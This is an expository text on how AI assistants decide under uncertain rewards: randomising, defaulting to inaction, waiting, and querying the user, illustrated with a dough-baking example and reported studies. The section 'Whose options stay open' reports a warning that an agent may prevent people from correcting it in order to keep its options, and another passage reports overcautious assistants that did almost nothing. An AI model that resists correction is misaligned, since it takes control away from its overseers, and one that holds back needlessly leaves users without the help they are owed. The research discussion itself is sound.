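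Raiffa could accept this reply. If the coin adds nothing once it has landed, and red and black are equally attractive, then a bet on red was already as good as a bet on the known urn. People who dislike unknown probabilities have to reject one of those steps. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory of choice under unknown probabilities lets them do so. Under one of its axioms, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either and can be better. The theory evaluates the mixture separately for each state of the world, as if the ball were drawn before the coin was tossed. Someone who instead evaluates the bet they hold after each result of the toss sees no benefit from mixing. The two sides of the inequality for maximum regret differ in the same way.

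The dispute matters less when there are many users. In a single kitchen, a coin toss never produces the average value of 5. But if the assistant works in a thousand kitchens and tosses a separate coin in each, the average value will almost certainly lie between 4.5 and 5.5, whatever mix of bread and pizza the users want.

### Dividing the dough or taking turns

If the assistant can divide the dough, it can make a small loaf and a small pizza. When value is proportional to size, this earns 5 under either candidate, the same as the coin's average, but with certainty. Unlike the coin, which averages the values of complete dishes, dividing depends on what partial dishes are worth, and that is rarely proportional to their size. A user who wants bread may value a half-size loaf at 7, because the first few slices matter most. For that user, dividing beats both the coin and a focaccia worth 6. If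 half the dough is too little to make an edible pizza, dividing is worse than the coin for a user who wants pizza.

Alternating is a third possibility when the same task comes up repeatedly. An assistant that bakes a loaf one evening and a pizza the next earns exactly 10 every two evenings from a user with a fixed preference. But alternating ignores the user's response to the first dish, which reveals which dish they want. An assistant that uses this response need not fail more than once. If it tosses a coin on the first evening and then bakes what the user wants, its expected total regret is 5 under either candidate, however many evenings follow. Baking focaccia every evening has a total regret of 4 after one evening and 8 after two.

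Eysenbach and Levine argue that random policies suit tasks in which the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. In their example, a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, and an agent that always looks in the left jar may never find it. Similarly, a physician may have to prescribe several medicines to a returning patient before one works. If option $i$ is the right one with prior probability $p_i$, and a policy chooses it with the same probability $\pi_i$ on every attempt, the expected number of attempts is $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$, which is smallest when each $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$.

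With 90% probability on bread and 10% on pizza, the best such policy bakes bread 75% of the time and takes 1.6 attempts on average. Probability matching takes 2, and always baking bread never succeeds if pizza is right. An assistant that remembers its failures does better than all of these without randomizing. It bakes bread first, then pizza if bread was wrong, which takes 1.1 attempts on average. Randomizing in this example is a substitute for memory, so physicians who keep notes don't need it.

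### The best random policy is easier to find

Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, give every final outcome a normal reward and a lower one, and assume that at most $k$ outcomes have the lower reward. Each possible selection of those outcomes defines one candidate reward. They maximize expected reward under the worst candidate, which is maximin rather than minimax regret. In their smallest example, choosing between two actions with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, while either action alone guarantees 0.

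Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced the model and showed that an efficient algorithm can find the best random policy even when many rewards may drop. Without random choices, the problem is NP-hard even when only one reward can drop, and Wu and colleagues show that it remains NP-hard for tasks with only two steps.

Suppose chance puts the assistant in one of several situations, and in each it decides which outcome to aim for. Since one outcome may fail, the assistant wants to spread its chances so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one. Random choices let it split each situation's probability among outcomes in any proportion. Without them, it must assign each situation's whole probability to one outcome. The difficulty comes from grouping these fixed amounts into equal totals, which is a well-known hard problem. The proof uses a version called 3-Partition, which asks whether a list of numbers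 can be sorted into groups of three with equal sums.

Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the two-step case with one possible drop. It guarantees nearly a fifth of the best worst-case reward possible without random choices. For longer tasks with many possible drops, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that reward unless P = NP. Solving the easier problem that allows random choices and then removing the randomness doesn't avoid this limit, because the optimal values with and without randomness can differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

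Randomising has an advantage only when the uncertainty is about rewards. If the assistant is instead unsure where its actions lead, even computing the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard in this model, whether or not the policy is random.

### Sampling one goal

Thompson sampling also chooses at random, but among the user's possible goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared this with averaging over all the goals. The language models in the system are long out of date, but the comparison is still informative because both methods started from the same beliefs.

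In one of the two test settings, a simulated person and a robot move around a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The person wants one gem and gives an instruction that may be ambiguous, such as asking for a red key when there are three. The system estimates the probability that the person wants each gem from their movements and words. The robot then either takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible gems, or samples one gem and follows the best plan for it. The other setting is a simulated household with tasks such as laying a table.

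| Measure | Grid, expected cost | Grid, sampled goal | Household, expected cost | Household, sampled goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's choices that were right | 97% | 91% | 87% | 59% |
| Share of the right choices that it made | 97% | 91% | 100% | 65% |
| Length of the joint plan (expected cost = 1) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Cost to the person (expected cost = 1) | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

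One of the 30 grid problems shows how sampling can do harm. The person asked the robot to unlock a red door, but there were two. One door led to both a blue gem and a green gem, while the other was a quicker way to the blue gem but put the green one out of reach. The blue gem was the more likely goal. A robot that minimised expected cost unlocked the door that kept both gems available. The sampling robot unlocked the other door 66% of the time, because planning for the blue gem alone ignores the green one.

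Sampling did better in the one grid problem where the system inferred the wrong goal, after the person had moved inefficiently. Minimising expected cost made the robot confidently take the wrong action, while sampling sometimes picked the right goal by luck. But sampling didn't reliably help when the system's beliefs were poor. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hid the person's words from the system, the sampling robot's plans were clearly longer in the household. They were slightly shorter in the grid, but the difference was within the margin of error.

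### Maximum-entropy policies

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* trains an agent to maximise its reward plus the entropy of its action choices, which is higher when those choices are less predictable. In a one-step task, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Eysenbach and Levine proved that this objective is the same as maximising reward against an opponent who alters the reward function in a particular way. In the one-step case, the opponent picks any probability distribution $q$ over actions, and action $a$ then pays $r(a)-\log q(a)$. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, its expected reward is

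$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\sum_a\pi(a)\log q(a)$$

The opponent minimizes the second part, including its minus sign, by setting $q=\pi$, which makes that part equal to the entropy of $\pi$. The worst case is therefore the expected reward plus the entropy. The opponent adds little to the reward of actions the agent takes often and a lot to the reward of actions it takes rarely, so an agent that always takes the same action gets no bonus. The same reasoning explains why a player shouldn't always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors.

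This doesn't make a maximum-entropy policy the right one for bread and pizza, because the rewards the opponent can choose from are not the assistant's candidate rewards. Given the expected values in the dough example at even odds, the maximum-entropy policy bakes focaccia about 58% of the time and a loaf or a pizza about 21% of the time each. Its maximum regret is about 4.4, higher than the 4 of always baking focaccia. It also wastes the dough about once in 700 times. If we multiply all rewards by ten, the policy bakes focaccia almost every time, although the user's preferences haven't changed.

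### Training on opposed rewards

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, June 2026) proposes ROSA ("Randomized Objectives, Set Actions"), a method for getting random behaviour directly from the candidate rewards. During training, a model produces $n$ independent answers to the same prompt. Each candidate reward function gives the whole set the score of the answer it rates highest. The training objective is the average of these scores, weighted by the candidates' probabilities.

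Suppose there are $m$ equally likely candidates, each satisfied by only one answer, which is different for each candidate. If the model gives the answer for candidate $i$ with probability $p_i$, at least one of its $n$ answers satisfies that candidate with probability $1-(1-p_i)^n$. Each equal increase in $p_i$ raises this probability by less than the one before, so its average across candidates is highest when all the $p_i$ are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this even mixture is the unique optimum for any $n$ of 2 or more. If there are two candidates with odds of 90% and 10%, their formula for unequal odds has the model give the corresponding answers with probabilities of 90% and 10% when $n$ is 2, but roughly 54% and 46% when $n$ is 16.

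One experiment tested ROSA on the hardest kind of disagreement, a reward and its exact reverse. A small language model read three integers and wrote five more. One reward function gave 1 if all five had the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other gave the negative of this. The two rewards always average to zero, so ordinary training had no signal to learn from, and the model performed no better than before training. Adding a bonus for diverse answers didn't help. With ROSA, the model's first answer satisfied a given reward about half the time, and the success rate rose as it gave more answers.

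However, choosing at random doesn't increase the expected reward of a single answer. A coin toss between rewards of 1 and −1 has an expected reward of 0, the same as a sequence of mixed parity. Choosing at random helps when someone can look at several answers and keep the best.

In the dough example, suppose there are two pieces of dough and the user eats only the better result. If the assistant chooses separately for each piece, its best policy is to bake a loaf 40% of the time, a pizza 40% and focaccia 20%, which earns 7.6 on average. Baking focaccia twice would earn 6, and an assistant that coordinates its choices can earn 10 by baking one loaf and one pizza. With only one piece, the same random policy earns 5.2 on average, less than the 6 from focaccia. The proofs for ROSA avoid this problem because they assume that each answer satisfies at most one candidate reward, which rules out a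 compromise like focaccia.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on mathematics problems. In one experiment, each of four reward functions required a correct answer in a different length range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. After ordinary training, the model mostly wrote answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. After ROSA training, it wrote answers in all four ranges with no loss of overall accuracy.

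In another experiment, eight judges scored each answer. Six, three or one of them were correct, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA handled the unreliable judges better than ordinary training or training on the lowest of the eight scores. Training on the lowest score works poorly because no answer can satisfy two judges who expect different answers. Every answer then gets a lowest score of 0, so the model has nothing to learn from.

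### Tossing a coin over a person

One objection to choosing at random is that a person affected by a decision is owed a reason that concerns them, particularly if the decision hurts them. If a user who wanted pizza and got a loaf asks why, "most people who buy this flour want bread" is such a reason, even if it was wrong about this user, while "the coin came up heads" has nothing to do with the user.

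Fairness gives the assistant no reason to randomise when it serves one user. Lotteries are a familiar way to treat people fairly when their claims compete. If two patients with equal claims need the only available organ, a random draw gives each the same chance. The bread reward and the pizza reward are two guesses about one person, so the assistant wrongs nobody if it ignores the pizza hypothesis because it is improbable. If a random choice turns out badly, the user bears the whole loss and nobody else benefits.

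There is some reason to choose at random when an assistant has many users. If it breaks every tie in favour of bread, the people who want pizza lose every time, whereas flipping a coin would spread the losses. Users can also agree to be surprised. If the options really are tied and no compromise is available, any choice will be arbitrary, and picking the dish that comes first alphabetically shows the user no more respect than flipping a coin.

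Wu and colleagues list practical objections to randomising that apply even when it gives a better expected result. Patients may not accept a random choice between treatments, and the law hasn't settled who is liable when a randomly chosen treatment goes wrong. A self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard for pedestrians to predict and for engineers to certify. Recording every random choice would let an engineer reproduce what the car did, but it wouldn't help pedestrians predict what it will do.

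## When is doing nothing a safe default?

An assistant that cannot find an action good under every candidate reward may fall back on doing nothing. In the dough example, doing nothing is not the cautious choice, because no other option does worse under either candidate. Doing nothing makes more sense when the assistant has further turns and may learn something in the meantime.

### Harm during the pause and harm after it

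People who call inaction safe may mean that the pause does no harm, or that the assistant can still do everything afterwards that it could have done before. The first claim is about the reward during the pause, and the second is about the best value still attainable after it. The optimal action value of the null action includes both.

Doing nothing can cause harm by removing the chance to act later or by letting someone suffer in the meantime. Raw fish left on a warm counter harms nobody for the first few hours, but by evening it is too spoiled to cook. Likewise, pausing when the oven is cold and two turns are left does no harm in itself, but it leaves no time to bake. A painkiller works just as well if the assistant hands it over an hour late, but the patient spends that hour in pain. If a drug works only when taken on time, a missed dose does both kinds of harm.

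In a moving car, both claims can become false within seconds, and the null action is unclear. Leaving the controls alone, holding the lane and speed, and braking to a stop are different policies, and a designer could make any of them the default.

### Leaving the default only when every candidate agrees

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, the economist Bewley (2002) assumes that people leave the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it. He adds this *inertia assumption* because his theory leaves many pairs of options incomparable. In the theory, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree about the future rarely bet with each other, and why investors avoid opportunities they find hard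 to evaluate.

We can apply the rule to reward uncertainty by replacing his distributions with candidate rewards. The assistant then leaves the default only for a policy that is better under every candidate. If the default is to leave the dough alone, focaccia passes because it is worth 6 instead of 0 under both candidates. A loaf fails because it is better than the default if the user wants bread but only equal to it if the user wants pizza.

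Focaccia passes Bewley's rule even though it isn't good under either candidate at a tolerance of 3. The tolerance test compares an action with the best one available, while Bewley's rule compares it with the default, and a poor default is easy to beat. On its own, the rule would permit even a focaccia worth 1. But Bewley also requires that no available policy, including random ones, be better under every candidate. A focaccia worth 1 fails this requirement because a coin toss between the loaf and the pizza is worth 5 under both.

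A milder version, closer to Bewley, gives the assistant a range of priors. Suppose the wrong dish is worth −5, because the user has to clean up and still has no dinner. If the probability of bread is $p$, a loaf has an expected value of $15p-5$, which is positive when $p$ is above 1/3. An assistant that puts $p$ between 40% and 60% can bake the loaf, but one that puts it between 30% and 70% cannot, because the expected value is negative at the low end of its range. The wider the range, the more often the assistant stays with the default.

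Inertia does protect the assistant from one kind of mistake. Suppose the assistant has planned a loaf but treats incomparable plans as interchangeable. It might switch to a pizza and then to a slightly burnt loaf, because neither switch is worse under both candidate rewards. It would then have a worse loaf than the one it planned. Economists call the repeated version a money pump, since a trader could charge a little for each switch. Under Bewley's rule, the assistant never makes the first switch.

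### Why the choice of default matters so much

The main objection is that the rule entrenches whatever the default is. Suppose a kitchen timer will bake a loaf at six o'clock unless someone stops it. The default is now worth 10 if the user wants bread and 0 if the user wants pizza. Focaccia is worse than the loaf for a user who wants bread, so the assistant lets the timer run and risks a regret of 10. The rule now selects the loaf instead of the focaccia, even though the user, the dough and the candidates haven't changed.

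The timer fits Bewley's theory well, because his status quo is what the person already planned to do, which need not be inaction. He concedes that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality". It is an extra assumption consistent with rationality, and choosing something incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational. He mentions that inertia has the advantage of simplifying life, since people change their plans less often and have fewer new alternatives to consider.

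That is a weak reason to serve someone the wrong dinner. If the user set the timer, there is a better reason, because setting it is evidence that they want bread. But the assistant can include that evidence in its prior without a special rule for defaults, and there is no such evidence if the timer was set at the factory.

A single candidate can also block every change. Hill (2018) points out that incomplete preferences arise naturally in groups, and Bewley's rule works like a committee in which every candidate has a veto. Suppose the user might be saving the raw dough for a neighbour, in which case leaving it alone would be worth 0.5 and making focaccia would be worth 0. The assistant must then leave the dough alone, however improbable this candidate is. It accepts a possible regret of 10 to avoid a possible regret of 0.5. With a long enough list of candidates, the rule will hardly ever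 let the assistant act.

The assistant must also apply the rule to complete policies. If heating the cold oven uses gas worth 1, then heating it and baking nothing is worse than doing nothing under both candidate rewards, but heating it and baking focaccia is worth 5 under both. An assistant that judged heating by itself would leave the oven cold.

Bewley found a subtler version of this problem, in which someone decides how much to borrow against an uncertain income without considering that an insurer may later offer them coverage. When the offer comes, they decline it out of inertia, because adding insurance to their existing loan would not be an improvement under some of the probabilities they consider. Yet borrowing slightly more at the start, and then buying a little insurance if the offer came, would have been better under every one of those probabilities, however unlikely the offer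 was.

### What waiting is worth

Neither the tolerance test nor Bewley's rule says how long an assistant should wait for information. Suppose the oven is hot, the dough keeps indefinitely, and the user reveals what they want with probability $p$ at each step. The discount factor is 0.9, so dinner loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Let $W$ be the value of waiting until the user speaks. After one step the assistant either knows the answer and earns 10 or is back where it started:

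$$W=0.9\left[10p+(1-p)W\right],\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{9p}{0.1+0.9p}$$

Baking focaccia at once is worth 6. Waiting is worth more exactly when $p$ is above 1/6, which means the average wait is less than six steps. Waiting is worth 3.1 at $p=0.05$ and 8.2 at $p=0.5$.

The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions. Harm during the pause and the loss of later options both raise it:

| Situation | Waiting beats focaccia when $p$ is above |
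|---|---|
| As above | 17% |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 1.5% |
| Focaccia worth 8 instead of 6 | 44% |
| Hungry user, who loses 1 at each step of waiting | 44% |
| Dough with a 10% chance of spoiling at each step | 35% |

The prior matters as well. An assistant that is 90% sure the user wants bread gains nothing by waiting, because a loaf now has an expected value of 9 and waiting is worth at most 9, even if the user is certain to answer at the next step.

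If $p$ is constant and the assistant is right to wait at one step, it is right to keep waiting for as long as the user is silent, since a silent step leaves it in the same position as before. In practice, silence is usually evidence about whether the user will answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user is at home and answers with probability one half at each step, and a 40% chance that the user is out for the day and won't answer at all. The chance of an answer at the next step starts at 30%, then falls to 21% after one silent step and to 14% after two, which is below the threshold of 1/6. The best plan, worth about 6.6, is therefore to wait two steps and then bake focaccia.

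### The delayed-specification game

Turner and colleagues call their general version of the fork, in which the user reveals the reward at a random time $t$, the *delayed-specification assistance game*. Let $\bar R$ be the average reward over the candidates, and $\bar V^*(s)$ the average of the best values attainable from state $s$ under each of them. The assistant's expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)+\gamma^t\,\bar V^*(s_t)\right]$$

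This holds because the assistant's behaviour before time $t$ cannot depend on which candidate is true, so it collects the average reward until then. From time $t$ it collects the best value attainable under the true candidate, which is $\bar V^*(s_t)$ on average. For an assistant that leaves the dough alone, $\bar R$ is 0 and $\bar V^*$ is 10, so the expression becomes the average of $10\times 0.9^t$, which gives the formula for $W$ again.

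Turner and colleagues write the second term using POWER, a rescaled average of the best attainable values that leaves out the current state's reward. If every state has the same POWER, no action can reduce the assistant's options, so it should maximize average reward. It should consider only POWER when every state has the same average reward, which happens when the assistant knows so little that all states look equally promising. The dough example falls between these extremes, because baking focaccia has the highest average reward but leaving the dough alone preserves the most POWER.

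When the chance of a reveal is the same at every step, the time of the reveal follows a geometric distribution. Turner and colleagues recommend this distribution for an assistant that knows only the average waiting time, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average. An assistant that expects the user after six steps on average would set $p$ to 1/6, the value at which waiting and focaccia are tied.

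Assuming that the wait follows a geometric distribution may make waiting look slightly better than it is. With an average wait of five steps, waiting is worth about 6.4 under that assumption. If the user will instead answer after exactly five steps, waiting is worth about 5.9, and the assistant should bake focaccia. The values differ because, under discounting, an answer that comes before step five gains more value than an equally late one loses.

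### Does inaction deserve a special place?

When the chance $p$ of a reveal is constant, Turner and colleagues show that the assistant can choose its interim behaviour by maximising an average reward minus a penalty:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\bar V^*(s_i^{\varnothing})\right]-\bar V^*(s_i)\right)$$

Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the world would have reached by step $i$ if the assistant had followed a fixed null policy from the start. The assistant is penalized for any ability it has lost relative to that state. The penalty's weight is 0.2 when $p$ is 1/6 and 1 when $p$ is 1/2, so an assistant that expects to hear soon should give up more to keep its options open.

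The term for the null policy is the same whatever the assistant does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and any other fixed policy could take its place. In this model, doing nothing is therefore a good choice only when it preserves more than the alternatives do.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), an earlier method that Turner developed with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, does give inaction a special place. The designer supplies a main reward $R_{\text{env}}$ and a set of $n$ auxiliary rewards, which may be random. With $\varnothing$ for the null action, the agent maximises

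$$R_{\text{env}}(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The penalty, with weight $\lambda$, measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve under the auxiliary rewards, compared with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing has no penalty.

This can go wrong in the kitchen example. With bread and pizza as the auxiliary rewards and two turns left, heating the cold oven raises the attainable value from 0 to 10 under both. The agent is penalised $10\lambda$ for heating the oven but nothing for leaving it cold, which makes dinner impossible. Turner and colleagues admit that choosing the baseline, and deciding whether to penalise gains in ability as well as losses, still depends more on judgement than on established method.

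Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grid worlds. In *Options*, the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, but it can then never get the crate out. In *Damage*, a person paces back and forth across the way to the goal, and the agent may bump into them. Turner and colleagues compared the AUP agent with an ordinary agent that had only the main reward. After ten steps, each agent received a new reward function that it had not known in advance. Its score was the reward from those ten steps under the new function, plus the best value it could still attain afterwards.

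| AUP agent's advantage over the ordinary agent | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random rewards on which it scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Mean advantage on random rewards | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage on random rewards | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage when the reward penalises the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage under the exact reverse of that reward | −2 | −20 |

With a discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250, so the advantages on random rewards are modest. Turner and colleagues note that the two very large numbers are to be expected, because AUP's designers built it to pass those tests. The last row is more informative. The AUP agent avoided the side effect and lost very little if the user turned out to want that effect. In *Damage*, though, it did no better than the ordinary agent on a typical random reward, and Turner and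 colleagues don't know why. They also didn't test an agent that stood still for the first ten steps, so the results don't show how it would have compared.

### Whose options stay open

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may act against the user's interests to preserve its own options. To keep pursuing its present objective, an agent that shares an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it. In the kitchen, an assistant could hide the dough from the user so that it still has dough to bake. The theorem takes the timing of the reveal as given, so it doesn't cover this possibility.

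One alternative is to preserve the user's options. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of future states that the person's own actions can bring about. In one experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. Doing nothing would have left the person trapped.

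Du and colleagues compared this method with an assistant that inferred the person's goal from their movements. When blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, the inferring assistant always succeeded if it considered only two possible goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when its list omitted the true goal, and to 50% when every space in the grid was a possible goal. The assistant that increased empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 2.6 under goal inference at its best.

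The failures show how waiting for information can go wrong. The inferring assistant sometimes moved a block onto the person's true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant had no new movements to learn from, and neither did anything useful before the trial timed out after 1,000 steps. In terms of the earlier calculation, the assistant's mistake had reduced $p$ to zero. Moving the block away would have increased the person's empowerment and ended the deadlock.

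### Holding back until the user moves

An assistant that works alongside its user may not have to wait for an explicit answer. In *AssistanceZero*, the assistant helps a user build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ structures. The assistant learned to watch while the user outlined the foundation, and then to dig out the rest itself. It also learned from corrections. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the user broke one extra block, it removed the others.

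Other assistants in the same study were nearly useless because they held back too much. A standard training method, proximal policy optimisation, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to avoid placing or breaking blocks. Simulated users needed 203 building actions with this assistant and 200 without any assistant. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number to 158.

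A different assistant, modelled on code-completion tools, acted only when it was highly confident of the user's next move. With a more realistic simulated user, it contributed 2.3% of the house and saved about 5 of 245 actions. The AssistanceZero assistant contributed 26% and saved about 66.

Such caution has a large downside in this game because mistakes do little harm. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so on these rewards alone a block is worth placing once it is more than 50% likely to be right. Unlike baking dough, placing a block is reversible, because anyone can remove the block later. The experiments compared whole training methods and did not isolate the value of waiting. In a trial, 16 participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

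How much the assistant gains from watching depends on how it interprets what it sees. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a robot that always moves after its user. The robot and user are building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the user knows which. They can safely place the first two blocks, since both shapes contain them. After that, one shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The user places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

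Suppose the user wants both blocks at the side and places one there. A *literal* robot assumes that the user acts as if working alone. Such a user would be certain to place the block at the side for the side-only shape, and would do so half the time for the mixed shape. If the robot's prior probability for the side-only shape is $b$, Bayes' rule raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

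This is below one half whenever $b$ is below 1/3. The robot then puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top wouldn't help the user either, because the robot would put its own block at the side. A robot that begins with more than 2/3 confidence in the mixed shape will therefore build it whatever the user does, even though it waited for the user's move.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the user chooses moves partly for what they communicate. A user who wants the mixed shape could start with either block, but starting on top is slightly safer because it makes the goal certain to a literal robot, while a block at the side could mislead it. A user who wants both blocks at the side has no reason to start on top. The pragmatic robot can therefore treat a block at the side as a clear sign of the side-only shape, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández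 Fisac call this robot corrigible because the user can always steer it to the right goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the pair to do as well as if the robot had known the goal all along. The proof requires almost perfectly rational players, and it applies only when each goal has its own distinguishing moves and the user loses nothing by making them. When the robot starts out confident in the wrong shape, the only reason starting on top is safer for a user who wants the mixed shape is that a literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. As those mistakes become rarer, the advantage shrinks exponentially, and the user has to choose more precisely to keep the signal clear. They demonstrate the method only on this two-shape example, without human participants. The method also needs a user who is present and working on the task, so it would not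 help an assistant whose user has left the kitchen.

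## When must an assistant ask before it acts?

An assistant that waits for information relies on the user to speak first, but often it could ask instead. Suppose the oven is hot, the dough won't keep, and the user is in a meeting but will answer the phone. Calling would interrupt the meeting, and we can measure how bad that is in the same units as the value of dinner.

Asking is *worthwhile* if it raises the expected reward by more than the penalty for asking. It is *forced* if asking is good under every candidate reward, while every policy that never asks is bad under at least one. Neither condition implies the other.

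### The condition for a forced query

Suppose the answer is truthful and complete, meaning that it identifies the true candidate, and that the assistant would learn nothing useful by waiting. If the query costs $c$, an assistant that asks and then does what is best has a regret of $c$ under every candidate. An assistant that doesn't ask has a maximum regret of at least $m$, the minimax regret. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, asking is therefore forced when

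$$c\le\varepsilon<m$$

In the dough example, $m$ is 4, the regret of focaccia. The last column of the table uses even odds, so focaccia has an expected value of 6 and asking has an expected value of $10-c$.

| Tolerance | Cost of asking | Is focaccia good? | Is asking good? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | No | Yes | Asking is forced |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Asking is optional but worthwhile (8 against 6) |
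| 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Asking is optional and not worthwhile (5 against 6) |
| 3 | 5 | No | No | No option is acceptable |

The condition doesn't depend on the prior, so it can force a query that isn't worthwhile. If the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants bread, perfect information would raise the expected reward by only 1, so a call that subtracts 2 lowers it overall. The condition still forces the call at a tolerance of 3, because a user who wants pizza would lose 10 from a loaf and 4 from focaccia. The minimax regret equals the value of perfect information at the prior where that value is highest, so a forced query is always worthwhile at some prior, but not necessarily at the assistant's.

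An assistant also does not always have to call if it can choose at random. If it calls half the time and otherwise bakes focaccia, its expected regret is 3 under both candidates, which just meets a tolerance of 3. But if the tolerance applies to each user's actual regret rather than the average over the random choice, the assistant has to call every time.

An answer can be enough to act on even if it doesn't identify the true reward. If each answer leaves a smaller set of candidates, the maximum regret after asking is $c$ plus the largest minimax regret among those smaller sets. In the pizza example, where the user hates exactly one topping, the assistant can ask, "Do you hate olives?" If the user says no, olives are safe, and if the user says yes, every other topping is. One question is enough even with twenty toppings, although a "no" doesn't reveal which one the user hates. If the user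 will eat only one of twenty dishes, the assistant may need five yes-or-no questions, each splitting the remaining dishes roughly in half.

### Unreliable answers

Suppose the phone line is poor, and the assistant hears the right answer with probability $q$, which is at least one half. At even odds, baking the dish it hears has an expected value of $10q$, and it can still bake focaccia for 6. The answer is therefore worth

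$$\max(10q,\,6)-6$$

The value of the answer is zero up to $q=0.6$, 2 at $q=0.8$ and 4 at $q=1$. An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. Below $q=0.6$, the assistant should bake focaccia whatever it hears, so the call would only interrupt the meeting.

The stronger an assistant's prior, the more reliable the user's answer must be to change what the assistant does. An assistant that is 90% sure the user wants bread, and then hears "pizza" over a line that is right 80% of the time, should still think bread 69% likely and bake the loaf. The answer can change its action only when $q$, the probability that the line is right, is above 6/7, or about 86%. An assistant that asks and then overrides the reply has wasted the user's time, and the user may reasonably find that worse than not being consulted.

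An assistant that asks and follows the answer has an expected regret of $10(1-q)+c$ under either candidate. If $c$ is 2 and the tolerance is 3, asking passes the tolerance test only if $q$ is at least 0.9. When the candidates are equally likely, the benefit of an answer that is right 80% of the time just offsets $c$, but the assistant's expected regret is 4, so no option is acceptable.

Several weak answers can be useful together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose the assistant gets two answers, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. They agree 52% of the time, and the dish they agree on is then right with a probability of about 69%. If the assistant bakes that dish when they agree and focaccia when they don't, it earns 6.48 on average. The pair is worth 0.48, but an assistant that evaluates one question at a time would see no gain from the first and never get to the second.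 (Asking one confused person twice is unlikely to produce independent errors.)

### When the question can wait

If the oven is cold, the assistant can heat it before calling. Heating is a common action with no regret, and all four options remain available afterwards. The assistant also has some reason to delay the call, because the user may mention dinner in the meantime and make it unnecessary.

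In the version where the dough needs kneading, delay carries a risk. Kneading is also a common action, but it rules out focaccia, so an assistant that kneads and then can't reach the user must guess. Suppose a call costs 2. Calling before kneading earns 8. If the assistant kneads first, suppose there is a 30% chance that the user says what they want unprompted, a 60% chance that the assistant has to call, and a 10% chance that the user is out of reach. The expected value is

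$$0.3\times10+0.6\times8+0.1\times5=8.3$$

so the question can wait. If the chance that the user is out of reach rises to 20%, and the chance of needing to call falls to 50%, the two plans tie at 8.

The assistant can therefore delay the question through any number of common actions, provided it can count on reaching the user before the plans diverge and asking won't be more burdensome by then. The latest safe moment is just before the first step that closes off an acceptable alternative, which may come well before the step that looks irreversible. Kneading, for example, removed the fallback before baking, the more obvious point of no return.

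### Which question to ask

With two candidate rewards, the assistant has only one question worth asking. It could ask many questions about a task with 50 unknown rewards, but most of the answers would not change its plan.

Regan and Boutilier use *bound queries*, which ask whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some number $b$. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so the assistant can rephrase the question as a *standard gamble*. If a loaf is worth 10 to this user and an empty plate is worth 0, "Is focaccia worth at least 5?" becomes "Would you rather have focaccia for certain, or toss a coin between a loaf and an empty plate?"

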